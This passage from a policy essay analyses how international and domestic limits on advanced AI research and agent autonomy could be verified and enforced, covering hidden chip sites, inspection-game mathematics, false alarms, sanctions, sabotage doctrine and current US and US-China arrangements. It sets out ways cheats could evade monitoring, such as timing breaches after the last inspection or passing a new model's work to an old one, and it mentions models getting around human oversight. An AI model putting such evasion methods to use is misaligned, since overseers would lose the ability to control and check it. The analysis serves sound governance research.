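By the formula, 10,000 hidden chips could run 200,000 agents, far more than the number of researchers at any AI company. But AI researchers also need chips to test their ideas. Epoch AI estimated in 2025 that OpenAI had used only a minority of its 2024 research compute for the final training of models it released, and that most of the rest went to experiments and other development work.

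Suppose the defector uses half of its 10,000 chips to run agents and half for experiments. Its 100,000 agents then share 5,000 chips for experiments, so each gets the equivalent of one chip for 72 minutes a day. With 1,000 agents, each would get five chips all day. Beyond some point, extra agents mainly lengthen the queue for experiments.

The disagreement about small hidden projects is mainly about how far extra research labour can make up for a shortage of compute. If it can replace compute, a hidden project with clever agents might keep up with much larger laboratories, but otherwise the project will fall behind however many agents it runs. The economists Whitfill and Wu tried to measure this in 2025 with data on four AI companies from 2014 to 2024. Extra labour could make up for the shortage in one version of their model, but not in the version that took account of how large the leading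 models had become. The sample is small, and for most of those years people rather than AI agents did nearly all the research.

China's laboratories offer some evidence for the importance of compute. Anthropic argues that they have world-class researchers but are held back by a lack of compute, and that they stay close to the frontier by exploiting gaps in export controls and distilling American models. Anthropic competes with these laboratories, so it has an interest in making this argument. But if it is correct, a lack of compute would hold back a hidden project even more. The largest known data centre by compute, Colossus 2 in Memphis, has 1.1 million H100-equivalents, according to Epoch AI. That is more than 100 times as many as a hidden site of 10,000 would have, and a declared laboratory may use several such centres.

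An eight-month lag also shows how far a project can get by following others. It can copy published methods, steal unpublished ones and distil finished models, all of which take less compute than discovering the methods did, but none of this puts it ahead of the projects it follows.

Whether a hidden project can overtake the declared laboratories depends as much on what those laboratories are doing as on the project's size. If they keep improving their models under a speed limit, a project with a hundredth of their compute probably stays behind. If a treaty makes them stop altogether, even a slow project can eventually pass them. A complete halt therefore requires better detection of small sites than a speed limit does. Any limit that leaves good algorithms poorly secured also requires better detection, because a spy can carry an algorithm out of a laboratory much more easily than 10,000 chips.

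### Which defections would stay hidden

Searching for buildings will not find a criminal group with six chips or a business that runs its agents on a few hundred. Chip tracking might prevent some purchases, but these defectors need so few chips that they can buy them second-hand or rent them. Enforcing limits on them has to rely on cloud providers, victims and people inside the organisation.

A state agency that wants tens of thousands of agents for espionage or cyberattacks needs perhaps 1,000 to 10,000 chips. Outsiders would probably not recognise a site of that size from satellite images. The state could also run the agents in an existing military data centre that inspectors have no right to enter, in which case no chips would go missing. Chip tracking could then help only if it also covered military chips, which states would be reluctant to accept.

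An attempt to overtake laboratories that are still making progress would probably need 100,000 chips or more, which is well above the minimum that satellites can detect. It would also need hundreds of staff and a large share of the chips that nobody can account for. This is the kind of defection that hardware controls are best suited to catch, and the kind that worries Amodei most.

The uncertain case is a state with 10,000 to 100,000 chips during a complete halt. It would have enough compute to make slow progress while everyone else stopped, and Koopmanschap and Barten cannot rule out a hidden site of that size. IFP argues that agreements on AI need high confidence that no such large unreported sites exist, and it wants American intelligence agencies to start looking for them now, much as they already track nuclear material.

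Better algorithms would move more defectors into that range. At the rate of progress that MIRI's draft cites, a project that needs 100,000 chips today would need about 11,000 in two years.

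## Whether cheating would be caught in time, at a price states accept

A state that could hide 10,000 chips might still decide against it if the risk of discovery outweighed the gain, so inspectors can prevent cheating without finding every hidden site. In the early 1960s the US Arms Control and Disarmament Agency commissioned the first serious attempts to calculate how large that risk must be, treating inspection as a game between an inspector and a party that may cheat. *Inspection Games* (Avenhaus, von Stengel and Zamir, 1995) surveys the field that grew out of this work and now also covers tax audits and fare dodging.

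### How likely discovery has to be

Let G be what a cheat gains if nobody notices, and L what it loses if inspectors catch it, both measured against keeping to the rule. If inspectors catch it with probability p, cheating brings in (1 − p) × G − p × L on average. Honesty is the better choice when that figure is negative, which happens when

p > G ÷ (G + L)

If G is 10 and L is 5, the chance of discovery has to exceed 67%. If L is 30, it only has to exceed 25%, so a heavier penalty can make up for weaker inspection. The repair company, at 100 jobs a month and $60 an hour, would save $1.44 million a year by dropping human review. If discovery would cost it $10 million, a 13% chance of discovery each year should deter it from cheating.

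*Applications of Inspection Games* (Avenhaus, 2004) describes a case from Munich, where the city treasurer complained that ticket inspectors collected only about half of what they cost in fines. But if inspectors checked every passenger, everyone would pay their fare and there would be no fines. An AI inspectorate would have the same trouble defending its budget, because years without a finding could mean either that it deters all cheating or that it fails to detect it.

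G and L also differ between states, so no single detection rate deters them all. *Inspection Games over Time* (Avenhaus and Krieger 2020) reports that administrators at the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects nuclear sites, tried to set a single rate anyway. The statistician Carl Bennett remarked that they were "looking for a technical solution of a political problem".

Weak checks add up. If one inspection has a 20% chance of catching a cheat, ten together have an 89% chance, because the cheat gets past all ten only 0.8¹⁰, or 11%, of the time. That would deter a cheat that stood to gain eight times what it would lose if caught. This works only if the checks fail for unrelated reasons and the cheat doesn't know when the last one is over.

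Von Stengel (2014), in *Recursive Inspection Games*, analyses what happens when the cheat can count the visits. Suppose inspectors have a fixed number of visits to spread over 12 months, they always notice a breach in a month when they visit, and the penalty equals the gain. If both sides play as well as they can, his formulas give these results for a state that wants to break the rule once:

| Visits in 12 months | Chance of a visit in the first month | Cheat's average profit, as a share of G |
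|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8% | 85% |
| 3 | 22% | 55% |
| 6 | 41% | 18% |
| 9 | 49% | 1% |

However heavy the penalty, the profit from cheating never quite reaches zero if even one month goes without a visit, because the state can wait until the visits have run out. If the inspectors commit to the random schedule in advance, the state follows the rule as long as any visits remain. A regime for AI would therefore do better to give inspectors a small chance of visiting each week than a fixed annual quota. Under a quota, the repair company could switch approval off the day after the year's last visit.

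### When the gain is decisive

If the gain from cheating (G) is 1,000 and the loss from being caught (L) is 30, inspectors have to catch 97% of cheats to deter cheating. A government that expects automated AI research to give it lasting superiority may put G even higher and L near zero, since nobody could punish it afterwards. A penalty then deters only if it comes before the government gains that superiority.

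The IAEA has aimed since the 1970s to deter states "by the risk of early detection". Avenhaus and Krieger express this as a formula. If a state would gain d for every month its cheating went unnoticed and lose b when caught, it will comply as long as inspectors would find the cheating, on average, in less than b ÷ d months. If it would gain 10 a month and lose 30 when caught, the average must be under three months.

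The theory has been applied to European stores of spent reactor fuel, where inspectors can check the seals on the casks each quarter between full annual inventories. To bring the average detection time down to six months at a store with 100 casks, inspectors could check 84 seals on one visit, 50 on each of two or 46 on each of three, so a single visit needs the fewest checks in total.

This formula assumes that the gain grows steadily, but a hidden training run may produce almost nothing for months and then a finished model. A better measure for that case is what the IAEA calls conversion time, which is how long a state would need to turn a given nuclear material into the metal parts of a bomb. The equivalent for AI is how long a cheater would need to turn hidden chips into a model that changes the balance of power.

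The hidden site of 10,000 chips needs about four months for a run of 10²⁶ calculations. If inspectors compare chip registers every 90 days, they may notice the missing chips only on day 90, leaving 30 days to respond. If they then take two weeks to rule out an innocent explanation, and governments take another two weeks to agree on what to do, two days remain to act. With 100,000 chips, the run would take 12 days, too short for a quarterly comparison to help.

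Daley argues that a regime gives no warning if it finds a forbidden run only after the developer has trained and copied the model. He wants reports from monitors during training, a fast procedure for challenging a suspect, and consequences that the parties agree on in advance.

Drafters can also give inspectors more time to catch a violation by setting the legal limit on computation well below the level that would be dangerous. The hidden site would pass 10²⁴ calculations, the cap in MIRI's draft treaty, on the second day of its four-month run. Inspectors who caught it after that would have proof of a breach and wouldn't have to argue about whether the model would be dangerous. But a low cap also forbids a lot of harmless work.

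Governments may waste whatever time they have to respond to cheating. The National Institute for Public Policy (2026), an American think tank sceptical of arms control, complains that Washington is usually reluctant to call out violations because it wants to protect the negotiating process, and that it keeps observing agreements long after its opponents have stopped. Delays that long would use up a 30-day window.

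### Ten cheats among 10,000 sites

More sensitive checks catch cheats sooner, but they also raise more false alarms. Suppose inspectors monitor 10,000 sites, of which 10 are cheating, and their method catches 90% of cheats and wrongly flags 1% of honest sites. They would get nine true alarms and about 100 false ones, so about one alarm in 12 would be right. A government that cut the power at every flagged site would shut down about 100 lawful sites along with the nine that were cheating.

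Inspectors could examine all 109 sites again with a second, unrelated method of the same quality. That would leave about eight cheats and one honest site, a much better list to take to a government. But it would also miss one more cheat and leave less time to respond.

Monitoring fewer sites does more to reduce false alarms. If inspectors monitored only the 335 to 1,325 data centres thought to be above 10 megawatts, the same method would wrongly flag 3 to 13 of them. This is another reason to apply a limit to large-scale AI research instead of to every firm that runs agents.

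Inspectors could not investigate every alarm from a single chip. The power-supply experiment described earlier raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours on one chip, and at that rate 10,000 chips would raise about 27,000 false alarms a day. Inspectors would have to ignore isolated alarms and look for many chips raising alarms at the same time. A training run on thousands of chips would probably still stand out, but inspectors would miss a group with six chips.

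False alarms also weaken deterrence, because honest parties suffer from them too. If an honest state faces a false alarm with probability a, and each one costs it F, Avenhaus's model raises the detection rate needed to

p > (G + a × F) ÷ (G + L)

With G at 10, L at 30, F at 20 and one false alarm in ten inspections, the required probability of detection rises from 25% to 30%. The increase is modest, but it grows with the damage a false accusation does, which could be severe for a company awaiting a stock market listing.

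Avenhaus found a second problem. If every state complied, every alarm would be false, and an inspector free to choose would do better not to inspect. Once inspections stop, states have a reason to cheat again. The inspector can prevent this by committing publicly and credibly to inspect at a stated sensitivity. A treaty should therefore oblige the inspectorate to carry out checks, because if it only had the right to do so, it could stop when relations improve.

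### What proof of compliance gives away

All of this assumes that states let inspectors in. In *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, Coe and Vaynman (2019) argue that states seldom do because inspections that reveal cheating would also show the other side things that help it in a war. Two rivals who agree to limit their weapons could settle their disputes on the same terms as after an arms race, and save the money. The lack of such deals is usually explained by each side's fear that the other will cheat in secret, but Coe and Vaynman argue that a state can remove that fear by letting the other side look.

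Monitoring must therefore reveal enough to deter cheating, but not so much that the monitoring state would rather exploit what it has learned than keep the agreement. Suppose deterrence requires a 70% chance of detection, but inspectors who achieve more than 50% would also learn how to cripple the other side's data centres. Then no level of access would be acceptable to both governments. If engineers found a way for inspectors to reach 80% without learning this, any chance of detection between 70% and 80% would work.

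If monitoring reveals nothing sensitive, the model allows a deal even when cheating promises a decisive advantage. With near-perfect monitoring, the other state would notice cheating at once and respond as effectively as it would have without an agreement. It loses nothing by signing, and both sides save the cost of the race. For AI, this also requires that the complying state be able to restart its research as quickly as if it had never stopped. A government whose research teams had dispersed during a long halt would be worse off than if it had never signed.

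Coe and Vaynman's starkest case is Iraq. By 1996 it had suspended its programmes for weapons of mass destruction, though it planned to resume them when sanctions ended. It still obstructed the most intrusive inspections. Coe and Vaynman argue that Saddam Hussein's government feared the United States would use the access to help overthrow it. American intelligence had missed much of the earlier work, some of which came to light only because Saddam's son-in-law defected. In 2002 American intelligence concluded, almost entirely from presumption, that the programmes were still running, and the United States invaded in 2003.

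Between the world wars, the great powers managed to limit large warships, which spies could count, but not armies or air forces. France wanted inspections to make sure Germany stayed weaker, and Britain resisted them because they would have exposed its own military weaknesses.

The trade-off is milder in a country with a free press, where civilian firms own the sites and much of the information is already public. This describes American AI companies better than Chinese ones, although it becomes less true of American companies as they take on military work. Harack and colleagues advise governments not to put AI facilities next to sensitive equipment such as advanced military hardware. Keeping them apart costs little if a government plans for it before construction, but a great deal afterwards.

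### Three inspections or seven

The 1963 dispute over a ban on nuclear tests shows how governments settle on an acceptable level of uncertainty. Time's *Test Ban Chronology* records that in August 1960 Moscow proposed three inspections a year, while the United States suggested 20. In November 1961 Moscow rejected any inspections, saying that the West only wanted to send in "NATO spies". According to the Arms Control Association, Khrushchev wrote to Kennedy on 19 December 1962, after the Cuban missile crisis, that he would drop his absolute opposition to inspections. Moscow would still allow no more than two or three a year. In February 1963 the United States lowered its figure to seven.

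American officials had earlier insisted that any inspection quota should follow from what instruments could detect, but it didn't. The Office of the Historian's *Summary of Print Volume VII* notes that the Kennedy administration was divided over how many inspections it needed. The Harvard Crimson's *Towards a Test Ban*, a commentary from the time, took the request for seven inspections as a tacit admission that a treaty needed very few.

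A made-up example shows why science could not settle the number of inspections. Suppose instruments picked up 100 suspicious tremors a year, 10 of them secret tests, and inspectors visited a random selection. Seven visits would have a 53% chance of reaching at least one test, and three visits a 27% chance. By the formula, seven would deter a government if the harm it expected from exposure about equaled the benefit of the tests, while three would deter it only if the harm was 2.7 times the benefit. Seismologists could improve the estimate of 100 tremors, but they could not measure how much Khrushchev minded being exposed. Under either quota, a state could also have tested safely after the year's last visit.

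After the negotiators set underground tests aside, they agreed on the rest in only 12 days, according to the JFK Library's *Nuclear Test Ban Treaty*. Both countries kept testing underground for decades.

Daley draws on Nancy Gallagher's history of the politics of nuclear verification, in which she argues that politicians decide what counts as "adequate" verification. Technical evidence about the limits of instruments and the cost of evasion narrows the range of reasonable answers, but someone still has to choose how much of the remaining risk to tolerate. In the test-ban debate, opponents of a ban pointed out that a state could muffle an explosion by setting it off in a large underground cavity. This could work, but how well depended on uncertain assumptions about geology and construction. Opponents chose the assumptions most favourable to a cheat, while supporters stressed how hard it would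 be to muffle a test and how much a state would risk by trying.

Governments have sometimes openly accepted the risk that some cheating will go undetected. When US Secretary of State George Shultz defended the 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles, he testified that "there is no such thing as absolute, 100 percent verification". Opponents of an autonomy limit will be able to describe a hidden site or a faked approval log that inspectors might miss. They may well be right, but that does not settle whether the limit is worth having.

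### Why better monitoring can make agreement harder

Domestic politics adds a stage to Daley's loop, in which states restrict access because they fear spying, and the restrictions make the other side suspicious. Legislators, armed forces and agencies whose consent a government needs can cite the remaining uncertainty to demand a higher standard of proof. Meeting that standard takes more intrusive monitoring, which revives the other side's fear of spying.

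In Coe and Vaynman's terms, better monitoring software affects both requirements. Inspectors need less access, but states can also safely give less, because the software extracts more secrets from the same data. If the second effect is larger, the room for agreement shrinks. Daley gives no measurement of either effect, so this warning is not a forecast.

His test case is also milder than an autonomy limit. Each side would declare large training runs in advance and let monitors watch them, with no cap on what it may build. He thinks this appeals to both governments only if neither expects a small lead to become permanent. A state that expected a permanent lead would have no reason to warn its rival.

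**Filtered disclosure.** Daley's first remedy is to separate proof of compliance from everything else a monitor might learn. The technical body would specify what each device can reveal and test how much leaks when someone combines many reports. It would also limit how long it keeps data and give the inspected state auditable records. The Open Skies Treaty, which lets countries fly unarmed surveillance aircraft over one another, already does something like this. The aircraft carry only agreed sensors with a set resolution, and the observed country may inspect them before take-off or supply its own (Bucknall, Siddiqui et al., 2025, *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?*). Filtering an AI company's records is harder than limiting the sharpness of a photograph. Researchers have measured and reduced leakage in six narrow verification tasks, but Daley notes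 that these results don't show that filtering would work across a whole regime against a hostile state.

**Neutral data centres.** Harack and colleagues propose a data centre that rival states would build, maintain and guard together. A company would commit to its code, models and data by hashing them, much as it would with the network gateway, and later send the encrypted originals to the centre. The centre would run tests that the other side had written and kept secret, and would release only the verdict, so neither side would see the other's material.

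If each test returns only yes or no, a thousand tests reveal at most a thousand bits, far too few to steal a one-terabyte model, which contains eight trillion. But a single bit might still be very valuable if it revealed, for example, whether a company uses a particular training method. Harack and colleagues therefore want ways to prove that a secret test does only what its owner declares.

States would also have to agree on how soon the centre may examine the records. After a six-month delay, many research secrets would be out of date, which makes disclosure easier to accept, but a four-month training run would finish before the centre could examine its records. States would also have to agree on where to put the building, since the host could seize it if the agreement collapsed. Harack and colleagues list a workable plan for such a centre among the research still to be done.

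**Joint testing.** Rivals can jointly test what instruments can detect before either has a negotiating position to defend. In 1988 American and Soviet scientists measured explosions at each other's nuclear test sites in the Joint Verification Experiment, which Bucknall and colleagues credit with helping to advance arms control. They consider research on verifying AI one of the safer subjects for rivals to share, though a partner could plant a hidden weakness in jointly developed equipment.

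The Group of Scientific Experts spent two decades developing methods later used in the verification system of the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty. Daley thinks AI needs much shorter cycles, perhaps starting with unofficial exercises among laboratories, chip makers and independent scientists. Participants should agree in advance on which kinds of cheating to test for, and should publish how uncertain the results are. Opponents could still argue that the risk was too high, but they would find it harder to invent a new technical doubt each time agreement came close.

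### Secrets that rivals may already have

AI Frontiers proposes whole-lab inspection, which would expose more than any of these schemes, but argues that the secrets are hardly worth protecting. Employees move between companies, publish their research and describe breakthroughs on internal messaging systems. Foreign governments can bribe or threaten insiders, break into networks and tamper with hardware before it arrives. If a country raced ahead alone, its methods would soon leak to its rival. If so, inspectors would expose little that wouldn't leak anyway, and the trade-off that Coe and Vaynman describe is mild.

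That is plausible for training methods, and the small gap between the best American and Chinese models is consistent with it. But the commentary doesn't measure how much rivals steal, and one side may steal more than the other. An American laboratory that leaks badly gives Beijing little reason to open a Chinese one to inspectors. Inspectors would also see information unrelated to algorithms, such as work for military customers, the weak points of a data centre and the names of the people who run it. Iraq's government worried about this kind of information, which a spy who copies a training method doesn't necessarily get.

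The claim also weakens the case for inspectors. If each side's spies can read the other's internal messages, they can probably tell whether its AI agents work unsupervised, and the two governments could rely on their own intelligence, as the naval powers did between the world wars. But if one side caught the other cheating, publishing a stolen message as proof would reveal how its spies had obtained it, and they might never get another.

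## What happens after a breach is found

A government that publishes proof of a breach still has to act on it. It can take one of its own firms to court, send in the police or cut off the firm's electricity, but against another state it has only the pressure that it and its allies are willing to apply.

### Punishing a firm

Fines are the simplest sanction, and legislators often set them too low. California's frontier AI law, SB 53, caps them at $1 million per violation. The repair company saves $1.44 million a year by dropping human review. If a regulator took back those savings and added a $1 million fine, cheating would still be profitable unless the yearly chance of discovery exceeded 59%. Fines under the EU's AI Act scale better with the size of the firm, at up to 3% of worldwide turnover for most breaches. Even that may not deter a laboratory that expects unsupervised agents to give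 it a lasting lead.

Cutting off something the repair company needs can work faster. American AI developers don't need a licence, so regulators can't withdraw one, but a cloud provider could close the company's account within minutes. The laboratory that rents the company its model could cut off access just as quickly. The company might then sign up elsewhere under another name, so suppliers would need a shared blacklist. These measures wouldn't work against a laboratory that owns its data centres.

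A regulator can also order a firm to stop using a system or to delete it. In 2021 the US Federal Trade Commission made Everalbum, a photo-storage company that had misled users about face recognition, delete the models it had trained on users' photos. A similar order against a model that agents had built in breach of a limit would take away what the firm gained, which a fine does not. However, a model fits on a few hard drives, so the firm could secretly keep a copy, and its researchers would remember how they had made it. The government might also want to keep the model. If it were the best in the world at finding flaws in enemy software, the armed forces would argue against deleting it.

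Criminal liability reaches the people who gave the orders. Volkswagen's emissions cheating is a close precedent for an approval step that works only during inspections. Its diesel cars cleaned their exhaust fully in official tests and much less on the road. University researchers measured the difference in 2014, and the company misled regulators for more than a year before the US government accused it publicly in September 2015. Volkswagen pleaded guilty in 2017 and agreed to pay $4.3 billion in US penalties, and one manager received a seven-year prison sentence. Anyone could buy one of the cars and test it again, an advantage that an AI inspector would lack.

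Prosecutors would also have to prove who switched off the approval step. A law could make that easier by requiring a named executive to certify the approval records. American law already requires this for company accounts, and a chief executive who wilfully certifies a false report faces up to 20 years in prison.

### What American law provides now

The main federal policy is *Promoting Advanced AI Innovation and Security* (Executive Office of the President, 2026), an executive order signed on 2 June. It directed agencies to design a voluntary framework under which a developer can give the government up to 30 days' access to a powerful model before releasing it to other trusted partners. The National Security Agency decides which models count, using classified tests of their hacking ability. The order expressly does not authorise mandatory licensing. In September, *Coalition Letter re Public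 Release of WH AI Framework* (2026), published by the advocacy group ARI, asked the administration to make its framework public so that Congress could draw on it.

The order also directs prosecutors to prioritize cases in which people use AI, including AI agents, to break into computers. Such break-ins were already crimes, and a prosecutor in a case like OpenAI's would have much the same trouble proving intent as the nonprofit LASST has in its civil suit.

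On 29 September Trump and the heads of six companies (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX) signed the White House Accord, a one-page agreement on safety controls, internal monitoring, outside audits and board oversight. Trump called it "morally binding", but the agreement states no consequences for a company that ignores it, according to *Can Trump's voluntary AI safety agreement be enforced?* (The News International, 2026). *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord* (Robles, 2026) reports that the vice president praised the administration's preference for working with AI companies instead of regulating them.

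The Accord originally had no dates. The companies agreed on some at a meeting with officials on 3 December, which Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, lists:

| Deadline | What each company has promised |
|---|---|
| 31 December 2026 | Form an internal team to monitor model safety, hire an external auditor, and announce a timetable for technical controls |
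| 31 January 2027 | Have minimum internal standards for those controls, and aim to hold a board committee meeting to review compliance |

The promises remain voluntary, and Stan notes that the auditors have no deadline for finishing. A company could therefore meet all its own deadlines before an auditor had examined anything.

One of the promised controls does concern what agents do. It should ensure that models "do not access digital or technical systems in unexpected ways", according to the White House statement in The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*. That might have helped in July, but it wouldn't limit how long an agent could work alone within permitted systems.

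State law comes somewhat closer to an autonomy limit. California's SB 53 requires the largest developers to publish a safety framework that covers internal use of their models, including the risk that a model gets around human oversight. They must also report critical safety incidents, normally within 15 days. The law sets no cap on autonomy, but California can fine a developer for breaking its own framework. If Anthropic wrote its 14-day wait into its framework, the state could fine it for starting on day ten. But Anthropic could change the framework, as long as it published the change and its reasons. New York's RAISE Act, due to apply from January 2027, has similar duties, a 72-hour deadline for reporting incidents, and fines of up to $3 million for repeat violations.

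If the repair company switched off human approval tomorrow, it would break its agreement with the other four companies and perhaps its contracts with customers, but it would not break any of these rules. A frontier laboratory that let agents design its next model would be in much the same position unless it had promised not to.

### Demanding access and accusing a state

The mildest response to a suspected breach by a state is to request an inspection. The Chemical Weapons Convention lets any member demand a challenge inspection at any site in another member's territory. The inspected state has no right to refuse, but it can keep inspectors outside the perimeter for up to 108 hours after they arrive in the country. In that time, a state hiding a breach of AI limits could easily switch an approval step back on, but it probably could not remove 10,000 chips and their cooling equipment unnoticed.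 An inspection that finds nothing embarrasses the state that requested it, and as of 2025 no member had demanded one, although members had accused one another of serious breaches.

If the suspect refuses access or the inspectors find evidence of a breach, the other states can accuse it publicly. It can then take years to get an admission. The Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty, signed during the Cold War, allowed early-warning radars only along the edges of a country, facing outwards. In 1983 American satellites spotted a huge one near Krasnoyarsk, deep in Siberia. The United States publicly accused the Soviet Union of a breach about six months later. The Soviet Union maintained that the radar was for tracking objects in space, and admitted the breach only in 1989.

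The other case concerns the 1987 treaty that banned ground-launched missiles with ranges between 500 and 5,500 kilometres. American officials believe that Russia began testing a forbidden cruise missile around 2008. They raised the issue with Moscow in 2013 and accused Russia publicly in July 2014. Russia denied the charge and accused the United States of breaches of its own. By the time the United States left the treaty in August 2019, Russia had deployed the missile.

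The hidden site of 10,000 chips would finish its four-month training run before even the quicker of these accusations was made. Technical problems were not the only cause of either delay. The Krasnoyarsk radar, for example, was one of the largest buildings in the region, and nobody disputed that it was there.

### Chips and sanctions

The accusers could then stop trade, starting with AI chips. This threat works only on a state that still receives the chips. On 16 November 2026 the US Commerce Department tightened its restrictions on China again, including on chips that Chinese firms rent in overseas data centres. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said that China could still buy Nvidia's H200 under licence but had ordered few of them while it built up its own industry, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). To punish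 China by withholding chips, a government would first have to sell it more of them. In MIRI's draft treaty, Scher and colleagues suggest something similar, with access to AI infrastructure for permitted uses as a reward for joining.

Sanctions can also return automatically. The UN resolution behind the 2015 nuclear deal with Iran let any party to the deal report serious non-compliance. Earlier UN sanctions would then come back after 30 days unless the Security Council voted to keep them lifted. Russia could not use its veto to protect Iran, because vetoing that vote would let the sanctions return.

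Iran began to exceed the nuclear deal's limits in July 2019, a year after the United States left the deal. France, Germany and the United Kingdom didn't start the procedure for restoring UN sanctions until August 2025, six years later. The sanctions returned after 30 days, though Russia and China refused to recognise them. An AI treaty could shorten the delay by having an independent technical body start the procedure, if states would let such a body decide.

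### Withdrawal, sabotage and force

An accused state can also leave the treaty. North Korea announced its withdrawal from the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty in January 2003 and tested a bomb in October 2006. That treaty requires three months' notice, which would cover most of a four-month training run. An AI treaty would need a longer notice period, and inspectors would need to stay with the chips until it ended.

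Under the law of treaties, a serious breach entitles the other parties to suspend the treaty or end it, although in a treaty with many members they generally need to act together. An injured state may also take countermeasures, which are acts that would otherwise be illegal, such as suspending a trade agreement. According to the articles on state responsibility that the UN's International Law Commission completed in 2001, countermeasures must be proportionate, reversible as far as possible, and aimed at making the other state comply. The injured state should first demand compliance and offer to negotiate, unless it has to act urgently. It may not use force. The articles leave open whether states that the breach did not injure, such as allies, may also take countermeasures.

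Sabotage fits these rules poorly. A cyber operation that corrupted a training run without breaking any equipment might qualify as a countermeasure, but giving the required notice would probably make it fail. An operation that burned down a power station would probably count as a use of force. Stuxnet, a computer worm that many experts attribute to the United States and Israel, wrecked about 1,000 Iranian centrifuges around 2010. It did not start a war, and Iran soon replaced the machines.

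The UN Charter bans force between states unless the Security Council authorises it or a state is defending itself against an armed attack. Some governments also claim a right to strike first when an attack is imminent. Training a model in breach of a treaty is not an armed attack, and a government that claimed it made one imminent would have to explain whom the model was about to harm. When Israel bombed an Iraqi nuclear reactor in 1981 and claimed self-defence, the Security Council unanimously condemned the strike.

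Data centres are vulnerable to attack. Ukrainian drones have damaged three belonging to the Russian technology company Yandex, according to *The AI accord leaves weapons out* (Mahmood, 2026), but Russia and Ukraine were already at war.

### What the MIRI draft would permit

Scher and colleagues designed their treaty to go beyond existing law. Parties would begin with diplomacy, sanctions and visa bans. If these failed, they could disrupt the forbidden work through "protective actions", including cyber sabotage, seizing chips and destroying facilities. Parties should treat such actions as a last resort unless time is short, and may not use them as a pretext for taking territory. Other parties promise not to retaliate against a state that acts within these limits. Scher and colleagues justify all this as self-defence, on the view that superintelligence built anywhere would threaten everyone.

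The same measures could apply to states outside the agreement, but a treaty cannot remove the rights of a country that never signed it, so an attack on such a country would still have to comply with the UN Charter.

Scher and colleagues acknowledge that their draft limits the time others would have to intervene. It leaves existing chips running under supervision, so a state that expelled the inspectors would have its hardware ready. Destroying the chips and the factories would give others far longer, because a state might need a decade or more to rebuild. They chose the permissive version as a compromise, and rely on strong verification and governments that are willing to act.

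The draft's enforcement measures target the development of superintelligence, so they would not cover most breaches of an autonomy limit. For example, they would not apply to a firm whose agents repair software without approval.

### Deterrence by sabotage

Some strategists would rely on the threat of sabotage without a treaty. In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google, and Alexandr Wang, then head of the data company Scale AI, described "mutual assured AI malfunction", in which rivals would sabotage any state's bid for AI dominance before it succeeded. They could begin with spying and covert interference in training runs, move on to open cyberattacks on data centres or power plants, and finally bomb the buildings. The threat is meant to deter states from making the attempt.

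Hendrycks and colleagues think the leading AI powers are already roughly in this position. They want governments to make it more stable by telling one another which steps they would take and in what order, and by building data centres away from cities. They consider AI systems that do AI research by themselves especially dangerous, because a small lead could then grow very quickly. The threat would therefore help enforce something close to Amodei's speed limit.

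In one respect, sabotage suits the problem better than sanctions. If it succeeds, it removes the lasting superiority that would let a state ignore later penalties.

Peter Wildeford and Oscar Delaney objected in *Mutual Sabotage of AI Probably Won't Work* (2025) that states may not see a rival's progress clearly enough to know when to strike, and that sabotage may do too little damage. A developer can restore a corrupted run from a backup and move it to another site. If a strike destroys the chips, a copy of the model may survive elsewhere.

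Threatening to stop a training run also differs from nuclear deterrence in its timing. A state can wait to retaliate until nuclear missiles are in the air, but it has to stop a training run before the run finishes, based on evidence about what people inside a secret building intend. A false alarm could therefore start a war over a harmless model, such as one that predicts the weather. Defenders of the strategy can reply that states will be tempted to sabotage each other even without written rules, and that written rules make mistakes less likely. That is a good argument for a hotline and agreed warnings, but a weaker one for expecting the threat to prevent cheating.

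### Where American and Chinese talks stand

During Xi Jinping's visit to the White House in September 2026, the United States and China set up a dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI and agreed to create a communication channel for AI incidents (ChinaTechNews.com, *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI*, 2026). Trump said then that he was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve the American lead (ChinaTechNews.com, *US-China AI cooperation and competition*, 2026). As of mid-November, neither government had publicly explained who would staff the channel or what would follow an alert (EconoTimes, *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear*, 2026).

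The presidents met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Xi urged the two countries to coordinate on safety, while Trump opposed global rules that could constrain AI, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026). A day later Bessent announced that they had agreed on one limit, that AI "should not be allowed to be autonomous for major military actions". This resembles a reserved list and goes further than the 2024 affirmation about nuclear weapons. Bessent didn't define a major action, and a single drone choosing its own target may not count as one. He also didn't describe a way to check compliance. The presidents are due to meet again in mid-December at the G20 summit in Miami.

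Mahmood doubts that a stronger agreement is near. He reports that American hawks want to extend their country's lead to as much as two years before negotiating, and argues that past strategic arms treaties worked because the parties were equals. The naval treaty of 1922 is a partial exception. Japan accepted three tons of battleships for every five that Britain and the United States could each keep, but gave notice in 1934 that it would leave. A two-year lead might persuade China to negotiate, as the hawks hope, but it would also give China more to gain from cheating once it had signed.

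### Ambiguous evidence, vetoes and imitation

A careful cheat could make a treaty breach hard to prove, as the case of the forbidden Russian missile shows. According to American intelligence, Russia first tested it over long distances from a fixed launcher, which the missile treaty allowed for missiles not meant for use on land. It then tested the same missile from a mobile launcher, but over less than 500 kilometres. Each test looked lawful on its own, and only someone who knew that both used the same missile could see the breach.

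A laboratory could do the same during a waiting period by using its new model for permitted safety work and its old model for permitted research, then quietly passing the new model's discoveries to the team using the old one. An embedded evaluator might notice, but a foreign government probably could not prove it.

Even if the evidence is clear, the guilty state may control the body that has to act on it. Each of the five permanent members of the UN Security Council can veto sanctions against itself or a friend. In March 2024 Russia, which had been firing North Korean missiles at Ukraine, vetoed the renewal of the expert panel that reported breaches of UN sanctions on North Korea. The MIRI draft would begin with a council made up of only the United States and China, so neither country could expect the council to condemn it. Scher and colleagues partly avoid this problem by letting each country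 verify compliance for itself and act on what it finds. No country could then veto a response, but there would also be no neutral judge of whether an attack was justified.

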